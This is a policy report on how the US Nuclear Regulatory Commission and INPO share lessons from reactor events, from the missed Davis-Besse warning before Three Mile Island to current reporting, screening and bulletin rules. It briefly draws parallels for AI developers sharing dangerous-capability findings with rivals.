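# NRC generic communications and INPO event sharing as models for AI developers

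## The missed warning before Three Mile Island and the two systems built after it

The United States has two systems for sharing the lessons of a fault at one nuclear plant with all the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, sends documents called generic communications to every company whose plant might have the same fault. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that the electricity companies founded in 1979, collects reports of events from its members and circulates the lessons among them in confidence. Both systems exist in their present form because of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which repeated, almost step for step, an event at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier.

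A licensee is a company that holds an NRC licence to operate a reactor, and the fleet is all the operating commercial reactors together. The fleet is small. The NRC sent its performance letters for 2025 to 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International, including Palisades in Michigan, which had regained its operational status but had not yet restarted. Ninety of the 95 were in the top performance category, and the other five had only one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. Serious trouble is rare at any single plant, so most of what a licensee could learn about it comes from other licensees' plants.

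### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, lost the flow of feedwater to a steam generator, the heat exchanger that removes heat from a reactor of this type. Without that cooling, the water around the reactor core grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as designed. But the valve stayed open after the pressure had come back down, and coolant kept escaping through it. Engineers class this as a small-break loss-of-coolant accident, even though no pipe has broken.

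Emergency pumps, known as high pressure injection, are designed to replace water lost in this way, but the operators at Davis-Besse stopped them because of a reading from the pressurizer. This tank is connected to the cooling system and normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held. The level was misleading in this case because the stuck valve was at the top of the tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressurizer. The level rose while the system was emptying, which made it look as though the plant had too much water.

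The mistake did little harm. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the crew stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate the accident there on 28 March 1979. The commission delivered its report that October (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

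The relief valve opened when the pressure rose and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until they closed the block valve. More than 100 alarms went off early on, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. High pressure injection started automatically, but the operators had learned to hold the pressurizer at a specified level and feared that the system was "going solid", which means filling completely with water and losing its cushion of steam. They cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

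This time the leak went on for more than two hours. About 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods and put the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired. Very little radioactive iodine reached the outside air. The most important finding here is that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone.

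### Who had seen it coming

Several people had worked this out in advance. The clearest warning came from Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at B&W. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, a memo of 9 February 1978 to the company's licensing manager, Dunn (1978) concluded from the Davis-Besse data that the system had held a mixture of water and steam when the operators stopped the pumps. They therefore could not tell from the high level in the pressurizer whether it was safe to stop. Dunn thought it fortunate that the plant had been at such low power, because at full power, with fuel that had been in use for some time, he judged it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel perhaps damaged.

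Dunn also proposed a remedy, which was to let operators stop high pressure injection in only two situations. In the first, the separate low-pressure pumps have been running for about ten minutes and are delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps can. In the second, the pressure is back to its normal operating value (2,200 or 2,250 pounds per square inch) and the water leaving the reactor is no hotter than normal. The water is then below its boiling point, so there is no hidden steam and operators can use the pressurizer level to judge how much water is in the reactor system. At Three Mile Island, neither condition would have been met while the valve was leaking and the pressure stayed low.

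The memo went to the licensing manager and ten other people, but it did not leave the company. In the thirteen months before the accident, B&W sent its customers nothing about the correct way to respond. It also had not told them that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before Three Mile Island.

The NRC had the same information and passed on just as little. It had done its own investigation of the Davis-Besse event, and in January 1978, a few weeks before Dunn wrote his memo, one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, had separately analysed the problem of pressurizer level rising while pressure falls. His work reached B&W, the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the agency. The President's Commission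 on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that none of this led anyone to notify the utilities.

A virtually identical event had occurred even earlier, in 1974, at a Westinghouse reactor in Beznau, Switzerland, but the NRC learned of it only after Three Mile Island.

The agency's failure had an organisational cause. Callan (1998), the NRC's senior staff official, recounts in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* that the NRC's predecessor set up an office in 1972 to evaluate reports of events at plants, and that the NRC dismantled it in a 1975 reorganisation. Plants kept sending reports, and the agency received far more than it could evaluate because the reporting rules differed from plant to plant and did not separate significant events from trivial ones. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found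 that the NRC had no systematic programme for analysing this operating experience and feeding it back to the industry. The commissioners asked for a briefing in February 1979, but the accident happened before the staff could give it.

One letter to the owners of B&W reactors might have prevented the accident, but that depends largely on what the letter contained. The crews at both plants were following their training. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later made this point about the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Recipients might have filed a notice that only described the Davis-Besse event, since a reader with the same training could have seen nothing wrong in what the operators did. Dunn was asking for something stronger, a change to the written procedures and therefore to what operators learned.

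### An office at the NRC and an institute for the industry

After the accident, the NRC temporarily shut down similar plants. Its lasting response was to rebuild the capacity it had given up in 1975. In July 1979 the commissioners approved a new group, which became the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD). Its job was to coordinate data collection, analyse the data systematically, feed the lessons back to plants, and assess how well the rest of the agency was doing the same work. The office reported directly to the NRC's executive director and was separate from the program offices that handled day-to-day licensing and inspection. The commissioners also told each of those offices to keep its own analytical capability. Callan notes that this duplication was deliberate. It made sense after Davis-Besse, because a second group might catch a warning that the first had missed.

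The industry moved at about the same pace, without waiting for the president's commission to tell it to act. Executives began discussing a common safety body in April and May of 1979. By 5 September there was a draft plan, which Loftness (1979), of the Electric Power Research Institute, sent to the NRC's chairman. Bill Lee of Duke Power was leading the steering committee. INPO was founded before the end of the year.

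INPO's system for sharing events began at another industry group, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which started a programme shortly after the accident to analyse events at plants and share the lessons. According to INPO's description of the programme, the institute joined the work in early 1980 and took over its management in 1981. By then it was called the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. The network included the utilities, the companies that supply reactors and the engineering firms that design the plants around them, so a supplier like B&W now belonged to the system through which a memo like Dunn's ought to travel. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1982) said the aim was a cumulative body of experience "fully accessible to all utilities".

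In 1998 the NRC's staff proposed to break up AEOD and spread its work among other offices, which would save about ten posts. Cost was one reason, and another was that reporting rules and inspection had improved since 1979. Callan argued that INPO now gave the industry a strong and independent means of evaluating its own experience, which weakened the case for a separate government office of that size. The commissioners agreed that December, on the condition that the work keep a degree of independence (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*). Most of the analysis of operating experience went to the agency's research office. This was a milder step than the one in 1975 because the functions survived, but the NRC was counting on the industry's system when it decided how much of its own to keep.

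### Informing, requesting and requiring

The NRC had formally accepted that division of labour sixteen years earlier. After the accident it drew up an action plan, one item of which required every licensee to have procedures for getting important operating experience, from its own plants and from other companies', to its operators and into their training. This step had been missing in 1978. The requirement was also a heavy burden, because somebody had to screen all the events in the industry for a licensee to meet it, and American plants alone produced several thousand reports a year.

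Under the NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program* (Generic Letter 82-04, 9 March 1982), INPO would do the first screening of events for all utilities. Each utility could then concentrate on its own events and on those that INPO had identified as possibly relevant to its plants. The letter went to all licensees of operating plants and to companies building plants or applying for licences.

The agency was doing three different things in that letter, and the differences between them run through everything else it does after an event.

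The NRC can inform licensees of something and leave the response to them, request an action that they may decline, or impose a duty that they are legally required to carry out. It did all three when it wrote to licensees about SEE-IN. It informed them that the programme existed and that NRC staff had reviewed it and found it acceptable. It "strongly encouraged" them to participate, but did not require it. It also reminded each utility that joining SEE-IN did not release it from the action plan, which still required it to have an internal procedure for handling operating experience and to see that recommendations turned into actions. Only a requirement can impose a fleet-wide obligation, which is a duty that falls on every affected licensee because of something found at one plant.

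In practice, the requirement made the request hard to refuse. A utility could stay out of SEE-IN, but it would then have had to find and pay for another way to screen thousands of reports a year. INPO membership remains voluntary, and every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, although several start-up reactor companies have recently balked at joining, as E&E News reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

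### Why the problem recurs in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It may define in advance a level of capability it would consider dangerous, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and then test its models for it. A conclusion by the developer or an outside tester that a model has reached that level is called a threshold finding. Rivals build similar models by similar methods and train them on much of the same material, so their models may already have the same capability or acquire it soon, whether or not anyone has tested for it. Somebody then has to warn the rivals, and somebody has to decide whether they may ignore the warning. B&W's customers ran reactors of a common make, so an engineer who understood the stuck valve at one plant could predict with some confidence what it would do at another.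 Two AI companies' models, however, can differ in ways that neither company knows about, so a finding about one is at most a strong reason to test the other.

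## Getting an event reported and judging whether it matters elsewhere

None of the early warnings after Davis-Besse led to a notice to other plants. Three federal rules now require companies to report events and defects by fixed deadlines. A team at NRC headquarters then sorts the reports to find the few that matter to other plants. This sorting depends heavily on judgement, and the NRC has had a lot of trouble with it.

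### Three reporting rules

The reporting rules are sections 50.72 and 50.73 and Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR).

| Rule | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.72, immediate notification | Licensee | A declared emergency | Straight after telling state and local authorities, and within one hour |
| | | A departure from the licence's operating limits to protect the public in an emergency | One hour |
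| | | A shutdown that the operating limits require; an emergency shutdown of a running reactor; a discharge of emergency cooling water into the reactor system; an event that will lead to a news release | Four hours |
| | | Serious damage to a safety barrier; a condition outside the plant's safety analysis; the start-up of certain safety systems; a fault that could have prevented a safety function; a contaminated person going to hospital; a major loss of communications | Eight hours |
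| 50.73, licensee event report | Licensee | Most of the plant events above; operation outside the licence's limits; one cause that disables supposedly independent equipment | 60 days after discovery |
| Part 21, defect report | Licensee or supplier | A defect in a safety-related part that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate; then two days for a first notice and 30 for a written one, once a responsible officer knows |

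An immediate notification is normally a telephone call to the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center. Staff there enter the report in a database, email it to the people concerned and post it on the public website by the next business day, according to the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024). The caller often knows what happened but not yet why.

The written report under section 50.73 explains the event. It must give the cause, the safety consequences, the corrective action, and the manufacturer and model number of any component that failed. The model number matters most to other plants, because they can use it to check their own equipment for the same component.

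Part 21 extends the reporting duty to suppliers. A company that finds a deviation in something it has sold has 60 days to work out whether it could be hazardous, and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. Its staff then have five working days to tell a director or other responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC. A supplier can therefore know about a possible defect for a little over two months before the NRC does. Some suppliers cannot do the evaluation because they do not know how a customer's plant uses the part. They must tell their customers within five working days of reaching that conclusion, and the customers must then do the evaluation.

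The NRC also has sources other than these reports. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) includes an objective for inspectors to identify significant issues that may apply to other plants. The agency also collects INPO documents and foreign reports, which should now keep it from learning of a foreign event five years late, as it did with the 1974 event at Beznau in Switzerland.

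### The proposal to drop some telephone reports

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate telephone reports of anything short of an emergency. The NRC asked for public comment that November. In 2020 NRC staff warned that dropping some of the reports could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events, though they saw room to make reporting more efficient. The agency agreed to consider the request in its rulemaking, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021).

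As a condition, the commissioners barred the staff from shifting the work of gathering and passing on the information to resident inspectors, the NRC employees stationed at each plant. They also required the staff to abandon the effort if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the agency would lose too much awareness.

In June 2024, NRC staff proposed deleting six reporting triggers: the discharge of emergency cooling water, a news release, the start-up of safety systems, a fault that could have prevented a safety function, a contaminated patient, and a loss of communications. The staff estimated the combined net benefit to the agency and the industry at $3.7 million or $4.7 million over the life of the rule, depending on the discount rate. With about 95 reactors, that is about $40,000 or $50,000 per reactor.

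One staff member formally refused to concur, arguing that the change would reduce openness and shift the burden to resident inspectors after all. Another suggested keeping the three triggers that concern emergency cooling, safety systems and safety functions, but giving licensees more than eight hours to report. That person also wanted to keep the report on lost communications, or at least to ask the states first how removing it would affect their emergency response.

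In the 1977 Davis-Besse event, emergency pumps discharged water into the reactor system. Under the 2024 proposal, that discharge alone would no longer require a telephone call, although the licensee would still have to describe it in writing within 60 days. The delay would not have mattered in that case, because the NRC had eighteen months to act. Losing the telephone report would matter more, because these reports automatically enter the NRC's tracking system and go on its website. Without one, the staff acknowledged, headquarters would hear of the event only if it came through another routine channel.

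By February 2026 the NRC had made the proposal part of a wider rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The wider rule carries out Executive Order 14300, which called for reform of the agency. The staff expected to publish a proposed version in May and a final one on 23 November 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules under the same order, for both existing and new plants. The table above gives the triggers and deadlines as they stood before any of these changes.

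### From a report to a decision

The NRC sorts reports using an internal instruction called LIC-401, which it published as *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019). NRR is the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which oversees operating plants. The procedure has four phases: collect, screen, evaluate and apply.

A team called the Clearinghouse, with members from several offices, collects the reports in a central database and meets regularly to screen them, grading each item Level 1 or Level 2. Level 1 is for items that seem neither significant for safety nor relevant to other plants. The team emails these to interested specialists and usually takes no further action. Level 2 is for items that may be significant for safety or relevant to other plants, and these need a proper evaluation. If the facts are incomplete, the team grades the item Level 1, marks it "continue to follow"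 and screens it again later, for example when the licensee has finished its root cause analysis. The target is to screen and distribute more than 90 percent of items within 10 days and all of them within 30.

Some of the grounds for Level 2 are numerical, and the main ones come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various combinations of failures are to damage the core. For an actual event, such as a loss of power from the grid, the team uses the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have damaged the core, given the equipment that was working at the time. The threshold is one in a million. If equipment was broken but no event required it, the team uses the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was broken, with the same threshold. A third measure is the increase in the yearly frequency of a large, early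 release of radioactive material, with a threshold of one in ten million.

An item also qualifies if another part of the system has already graded it as serious. NRC inspectors rate their findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of rising significance, and any finding rated white or higher qualifies. A violation at severity level III or worse also qualifies, as does an event rated 1 or higher on the international scale for nuclear events.

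The other grounds are a list of sixteen qualitative guidelines. They include:

- a new or novel way of failing, or an unexpected interaction between systems;
- inappropriate actions by operators that substantially affect safety;
- a defect, even a hidden one, that could stop a part from doing its safety job;
- a possible pattern of similar events;
- a counterfeit part;
- an accident in another industry, such as aviation or chemicals, with a lesson for nuclear plants;
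- a request from a specialist in the subject.

If team members disagree, the leader polls them.

A Level 2 item normally goes to an issue manager, who studies it in depth and writes a closure memorandum with recommendations. The manager may recommend doing nothing. The chief of the branch that runs the programme decides whether to accept the recommendations, consulting other managers if necessary. The options include an internal message, a notice to licensees, a demand for answers and an order.

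### The test of generic applicability

An event is generic if its cause could also exist at other plants. LIC-401 lists this as a ground for Level 2 but sets no threshold for it, and most of its criteria concern how serious an event was where it happened. Someone therefore has to find out what caused the event, where else that cause exists, and whether it would do the same harm there.

The NRC has a companion procedure for defects in parts, *Procedures for Handling Deficiency Reports*, which it revised in December 2025. When it is unclear how far a problem extends, a coordinator contacts the licensee or supplier. The Clearinghouse pays particular attention to reports from suppliers that could not evaluate the defect, and to reports from a single licensee when there is no easy way to tell who else has the part. It also sends the information to the resident inspectors at any unit that might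 have the problem.

The Davis-Besse event would probably have passed this screen. It did little harm, but the operators' decision to stop the emergency pumps fits the guideline on inappropriate operator actions. To establish that the event was generic, someone would have had to recognise, as Dunn did, that other crews could make the same decision.

### An invented event

The following event and its numbers are invented. A plant has two emergency diesel generators, which supply the safety equipment if power from the grid fails. One does not start in a routine test, and engineers find a cracked relay, a type of electrical switch. They determine that it broke ten days earlier. Grid power did not fail during that time, so the relevant measure is the increase in core damage probability over those ten days.

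Suppose the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average and a healthy diesel fails 3 percent of the time. Suppose also that when both diesels are out, the operators fail to restore power or cool the core by other means 2 percent of the time.

- The chance of losing grid power in ten days is 0.03 × 10/365, or about 8.2 × 10⁻⁴.
- With one diesel broken, the chance of core damage in that time is 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.03 × 0.02, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷.
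- With both diesels healthy, it would have been 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.
- The increase is the difference between them, about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

This is roughly half the one-in-a-million threshold. By these numbers, the relay would have had to stay broken for three weeks to reach it.

Suppose the second diesel has a relay from the same batch. The diesel worked when tested, but its chance of failing is now higher than 3 percent. If engineers put it at 20 percent, the increase is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, more than three times the threshold. The event at the plant is the same, but the item moves from Level 1 to Level 2 because someone asked where else the relay was installed.

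The relay failure would meet the qualitative guidelines even without the second calculation. Heat had cracked the relay's casing years before the manufacturer expected, which is both a new failure mode and a defect in a safety-related part. The issue manager would then get a list of customers from the manufacturer. If 22 plants have the relay but only nine keep it in a hot cabinet, the problem is generic to those nine, and the other 13 may only need to be informed.

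Reporting and screening can be slow. One diesel still worked, so the fault alone would not require a telephone call. If the licence allows a diesel to be out of service for only three days, the plant has exceeded its limits and must submit a written report within 60 days. If the report arrives on the last day and screening takes another ten, the Clearinghouse will have taken 70 days to grade the event. The resident inspector would probably hear about the relay on the first day, which is one reason the NRC does not want to depend on paperwork alone.

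The result is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it. American plants have 234 emergency diesels, so engineers have plenty of experience to draw on when estimating how often one fails to start. AI developers have no comparable record linking a fault in a model to the probability of a defined disaster, so they could adopt the qualitative guidelines much more easily than the threshold of one in a million.

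### What the 2003 task force found, and what came after

The NRC developed LIC-401 after failing to coordinate its use of operating experience. In 1999 it had divided the work of AEOD, its independent office for analysing events, between two other offices. Three years later serious damage was found on the lid of a reactor vessel, again at Davis-Besse, and the agency set up a task force to examine how it was using operating experience. In *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report*, Ader, Barker and colleagues (2003) concluded that the agency was performing all the necessary functions but had no clear vision of how they should work together, which they judged the programme's most significant weakness. Nobody had updated the agency-level procedures since AEOD was broken up, and no individual was responsible for coordinating the work.

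The NRC had plenty of data, but much of it was hard to access. Some reports never reached a central group for screening, and no single group acted as a clearinghouse. Technical staff did not routinely receive information about problems in the industry, so they could not apply their expertise to it. An employee who noticed something that might affect other plants had no convenient way to pass it on.

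Ader and colleagues also considered the lack of evaluation a significant weakness. Several groups were analysing data and plotting trends, but few people were working out what the trends meant or whether the agency's earlier actions had solved anything. The NRC had had much the same problem before Three Mile Island. In 1998 the commissioners had required that the work keep a degree of independence, but that had not ensured that anyone was in charge of it.

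The NRC launched its present programme, centred on a Clearinghouse, in 2005. The task force had also asked for periodic checks on whether the programme was working. The agency carried these out every two years from 2006 to 2012, then stopped for lack of resources, and staff held quarterly retreats to discuss improvements instead. In an audit of how the agency uses operating experience to oversee emergency diesel generators, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found no formal evaluation since 2012.

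Staff told the auditors that LIC-401 was out of date and of limited use. They had not opened an "issue for resolution", the formal file that an issue manager is supposed to handle, since 2018. The current revision, dated October 2019, therefore described a central step that staff had already stopped using. They worked instead from informal instruction sheets, of which the auditors listed eleven, and from word-of-mouth advice from colleagues. The NRC Office of the Inspector General still concluded that the agency was using operating experience effectively when it inspected diesel generators, so information was evidently reaching inspectors through the informal arrangements.

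The specialist groups were in worse condition. The NRC has technical review groups that are meant to search reports in their field for patterns the Clearinghouse might miss. Two of them cover diesel generators and list 14 members between them. Nine did not know they were members. One member had left the agency in 2022, and another had not worked in the listed office for about eight years and had never evaluated a diesel report.

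The 2019 revision was due for review in October 2024, and the NRC appears not to have replaced it. In its *Staff Response to Recommendations from OIG-25-A-10*, the NRC accepted all the auditors' recommendations but had not decided whether to update LIC-401 or move its contents into a handbook for the directive above it. It set a target of June 2026. The four phases and the thresholds are therefore the official procedure and probably a fair guide to what staff look for, but they don't reliably describe how staff handle items from day to day.

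### Missing a problem and crying wolf

A screening system can miss a generic problem or send plants too many trivial warnings. A missed problem goes unnoticed until it happens again elsewhere and investigators find the earlier report in the files, as they did after Three Mile Island. Excessive warnings are obvious immediately because backlogs grow, people complain about cost, and recipients file notices without reading them.

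One error can also cause the other, as it did at the NRC before 1979, when trivial reports crowded out significant ones.

The relative harm of the two errors depends on the stage. If the Clearinghouse gives Level 2 to an item that turns out not to matter, a few NRC staff lose some time, but if the agency sends out a needless notice, engineers at dozens of plants have to read it and decide what to do. It therefore makes sense to be generous at the first screen and strict about what goes out to licensees. LIC-401 roughly follows this pattern, since any one of the grounds can justify Level 2, while a notice must pass review by the issue manager and the branch chief.

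The main protection against missing an important event is to review the Level 1 items together, since a fault that looks trivial once may matter if it keeps recurring. The auditors did this for diesel generators, reviewing 94 inspection findings of very low significance from March 2019 to May 2024, and found no continuous upward trend. Within the NRC, this is partly the job of the technical review groups, so it matters a good deal that most members of the two diesel groups did not know they belonged to them.

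A system like this tends to face pressure to require fewer reports. The staff estimated the benefit of dropping six telephone reports at $3.7 million, but nobody can put a dollar value on a warning that the agency might miss as a result. Anyone drafting an AI incident-reporting law will face the same imbalance. The NRC's performance measure does not correct for it, since LIC-401 sets a target for how quickly the Clearinghouse screens reports but none for how often its screening decisions are right. The agency could find out how often they are right by checking a sample of old Level 1 items every few years to see whether the same fault had since appeared at another plant.

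## Choosing between a bulletin, a generic letter and an information notice

Once NRC staff decide that a problem may exist at other plants, they have to choose how to tell those plants. The agency has six kinds of generic communication, and its internal rules for using them are in Management Directive 8.18. The table below follows the edition the NRC (2009) approved in March 2009. A newer edition took effect in December 2015, according to the index in the NRC's *Volume 8*, so some details may have changed.

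The Committee to Review Generic Requirements (CRGR) is the NRC's internal body for checking demands it wants to make of many plants at once. A commitment is a licensee's written promise to the NRC, for example to replace a part by a certain date.

| Document | Permitted uses | Prohibited uses | Who approves drafting | Main reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin | Request urgent action, information, analysis or commitments; require a written answer | Require action or commitments; request long-term action | Office director or executive team | CRGR, advisory committee and notice to the commissioners, any of which may come afterwards |
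| Generic letter | Make the same kinds of request, and ask for a report when the work is done; require a written answer | Require commitments | Office director or executive team | CRGR and advisory committee, normally twice each; at least 30 days of public comment; notice to the commissioners |
| Regulatory issue summary | Explain an NRC position; endorse an industry solution; invite voluntary information or participation | Give guidance on carrying out rules; replace another type of document | Division director or office leadership; office director if it endorses an industry solution to a technical issue | Usually an informal CRGR check; normally public comment if it endorses an industry solution |
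| Information notice | Report recent operating experience or research | Convey or imply requirements; interpret regulations; request information or action | Branch chief | No CRGR review or public comment |
| Security advisory | Describe an urgent security weakness; recommend voluntary measures | Imply new requirements; require information or action | Division director in the security office | Agreement of the licensing offices |
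| Threat advisory | Pass on intelligence about threats; suggest or request voluntary precautions | Request information; require action or commitments | Division director in the security office; the NRC's executive director authorises each one | Other offices, if there is time |

NRC staff choose mainly by how urgent the problem is and whether they need an answer. The invented relay from the previous section could crack in hot cabinets at nine plants. The NRC could describe the crack in an information notice and leave licensees to check their own cabinets, but it would not learn who had checked. It could use a generic letter to ask every licensee whether it had the relay, where the relay was and what the licensee planned to do, and every licensee would have to reply. It could use a bulletin to ask the same questions much sooner and request a quick fix, such as extra cooling for the cabinets.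 Staff may not use a bulletin to request long-term action, so they could not use one to request that licensees replace the relays over several years.

### Licensees must answer a bulletin but may decline the action

The NRC uses bulletins for very urgent problems, but a bulletin only obliges a licensee to reply in writing. That obligation rests on section 50.54(f), the rule under which the NRC can question licensees and demand sworn answers. The NRC can also use a bulletin to request that a plant inspect a part or change a procedure, but the licensee can refuse. To require the action, the agency normally needs an order, which is legally binding, or a new rule. If the result is a backfit, meaning a new or changed requirement for a plant that already has its licence, the agency must also justify it.

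This distinction is easy to miss, even for the NRC's own auditors. A draft of the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) warned that the agency might be unable to "enforce" actions it had requested or required. NRC staff objected that no generic communication can impose an enforceable requirement to act, and the auditors changed the word to "pursue". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*, a guide for the public, describes later supplements to bulletins as requiring action, although a supplement is still a generic communication.

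Licensees may not feel free to decline a request in a generic communication. In June 1998 the Senate Committee on Appropriations accused the NRC of using informal methods to impose requirements while avoiding the legal steps for doing so. Its examples included "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow", according to the NRC's paper on revising the programme (NRC, 1999). In August the Nuclear Energy Institute sent a letter asking for stricter review.

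The committee had a point, because a request carries more weight when it comes from the agency that inspects the plant and can suspend its licence. The compulsory answer adds pressure, since a licensee that declines must tell the NRC in writing, and the replies become public records under the directive. The NRC gets much of the effect of a requirement without having to justify one, and it also learns which plants have the problem.

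A bulletin would have suited Dunn's 1978 warning at B&W. The NRC could have used it to request that owners of B&W reactors adopt Dunn's two conditions for stopping the emergency pumps, and each owner would have had to report whether it had done so. An information notice could have described what happened at Davis-Besse, but staff could not have used it to request the new procedure.

### Urgent documents can go out before review

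A generic letter goes through several reviews before it is issued. Senior managers approve the idea, and staff write a draft with a summary of its costs and benefits. The draft goes to the CRGR and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, either of which may agree to skip this first review. The NRC then publishes the draft for public comment, which must last at least 30 days and preferably 60, and may also hold a public meeting. After staff address the comments, the CRGR must endorse the final version, the advisory committee has another chance to request a briefing, and the commissioners receive a paper announcing the letter.

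A bulletin goes through most of the same checks as a generic letter, including review by lawyers and enforcement staff. But it has no comment period, and staff may issue it before completing the reviews.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before putting identical questions to ten or more respondents. Applying separately for each bulletin could delay an urgent safety question, so the OMB has given the NRC standing approval numbers, one for urgent requests and one for others. Staff must still estimate accurately how much work answering will take.

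The NRC Office of the Inspector General measured how quickly the agency could respond. After workers discovered a cavity in the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse on 7 March 2002, the NRC issued an information notice within five days and a bulletin within 11. In 1992, a cancer patient died partly from a radiation overdose after a radioactive source came loose during treatment. The NRC issued a bulletin 17 days after the death and one day after it heard of a second loose source. The minimum comment period for a generic letter is longer than the NRC took to issue either bulletin.

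These cases were unusual, and NRC managers told the auditors that a generic communication generally took at least several months. The mildest document is not always the fastest. An information notice on missing fire protection in the gaps between buildings took 18 days in 2005, longer than the Davis-Besse bulletin took.

The advisory committee may play a smaller part in future. Under Executive Order 14300, it is limiting its work to what the law requires and what the commissioners request, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*.

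### A loose pipe lining in Arkansas

Information Notice 2026-01, the NRC's *Degradation of Carbon Fiber Reinforced Polymer Composite Used for Piping Repair* (2026), is a good example of the mildest of the three forms. In October 2021, staff at Unit 2 of Arkansas Nuclear One found that part of a carbon-fibre lining, which the licensee had installed to slow corrosion, had come off the inside of a cooling-water pipe. The loose material had caught in a screen downstream, and pressure was building up behind it. The lining was also peeling at one end, where the installers had not fitted a ring to clamp it in place.

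A loose piece of lining could drift into safety equipment, even though the pipe was not safety equipment. Over the previous ten years, the NRC had also approved several proposals to use such linings in safety-related pipes, although only one plant had gone ahead. Experience with that plant's particular product and installation process was limited but had not shown the same damage.

In the notice, the NRC recommends careful choice of materials, controlled installation, tests on sample panels made at the same time as the lining, regular inspection and trained staff. It expects recipients to check whether the event is relevant to their plants and to consider acting, but says that "nothing in this IN should be interpreted to require specific action". A licensee could read the notice, decide that its linings were sound and do nothing, without having to tell the agency.

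This is a sensible way to handle a problem of uncertain reach and modest risk, but it was slow. The notice came out on 9 January 2026, more than four years after the event. The sign-off sheet covers only the last few months. Technical staff signed between 16 and 19 September 2025, and nobody signed again until mid-December, a gap that included a federal government shutdown. Enforcement staff, lawyers and OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, all have entries before the final signature. That is a lot of clearance for a document that can't be used to request action, and well beyond the branch chief's approval that the 2009 directive called for.

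### Security warnings outside the public channel

Publishing a security weakness can help an attacker, so the NRC uses two other documents for security warnings. Security advisories mostly concern weaknesses and protective measures. Threat advisories, officially called Information Assessment Team advisories, contain information about possible attacks. The security office may send a threat advisory before other offices have seen it if there is no time to consult them.

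The NRC decides how much of each generic communication to publish. It withheld the text of a cyber security advisory in December 2017 (NRC, 2017) and of an advisory about threats against nuclear facilities in November 2018 (NRC, 2018). It still released the title and date of each, and the classes of licensee that had received it, so outsiders can see that the warnings exist. AI companies may need a similar option, since a full account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could itself be dangerous.

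Many security advisories are more routine. The NRC's *Security Advisories 2024* (2024) lists twenty. Eighteen of them concerned seven public events, such as the party conventions and a NATO summit, with separate versions for different classes of licensee. The full text of one from February 2026, *National Special Security Event* (2026), is public. In it, the NRC asks research and other non-power reactors within about 50 miles of the State of the Union address to stay alert and recommends that they consider extra protection. The advisory expired the day after the speech.

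The NRC had few rules for using these documents before it adopted the present ones. Until the attacks of 11 September 2001, it sent threat advisories rarely and only to inform. In October 2001 it announced the safeguards advisory, the forerunner of today's security advisory. Managers had created it because they thought the normal programme was too slow.

Between the attacks and late January 2005, the agency issued at least 65 advisories of the two types. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that only 25 just gave information. In the other 40, security staff requested or seemed to require action, asked for information or gave guidance on regulations. About one in seven of the 65 contained apparent requirements. A senior representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that the NRC was creating new requirements without the necessary review.

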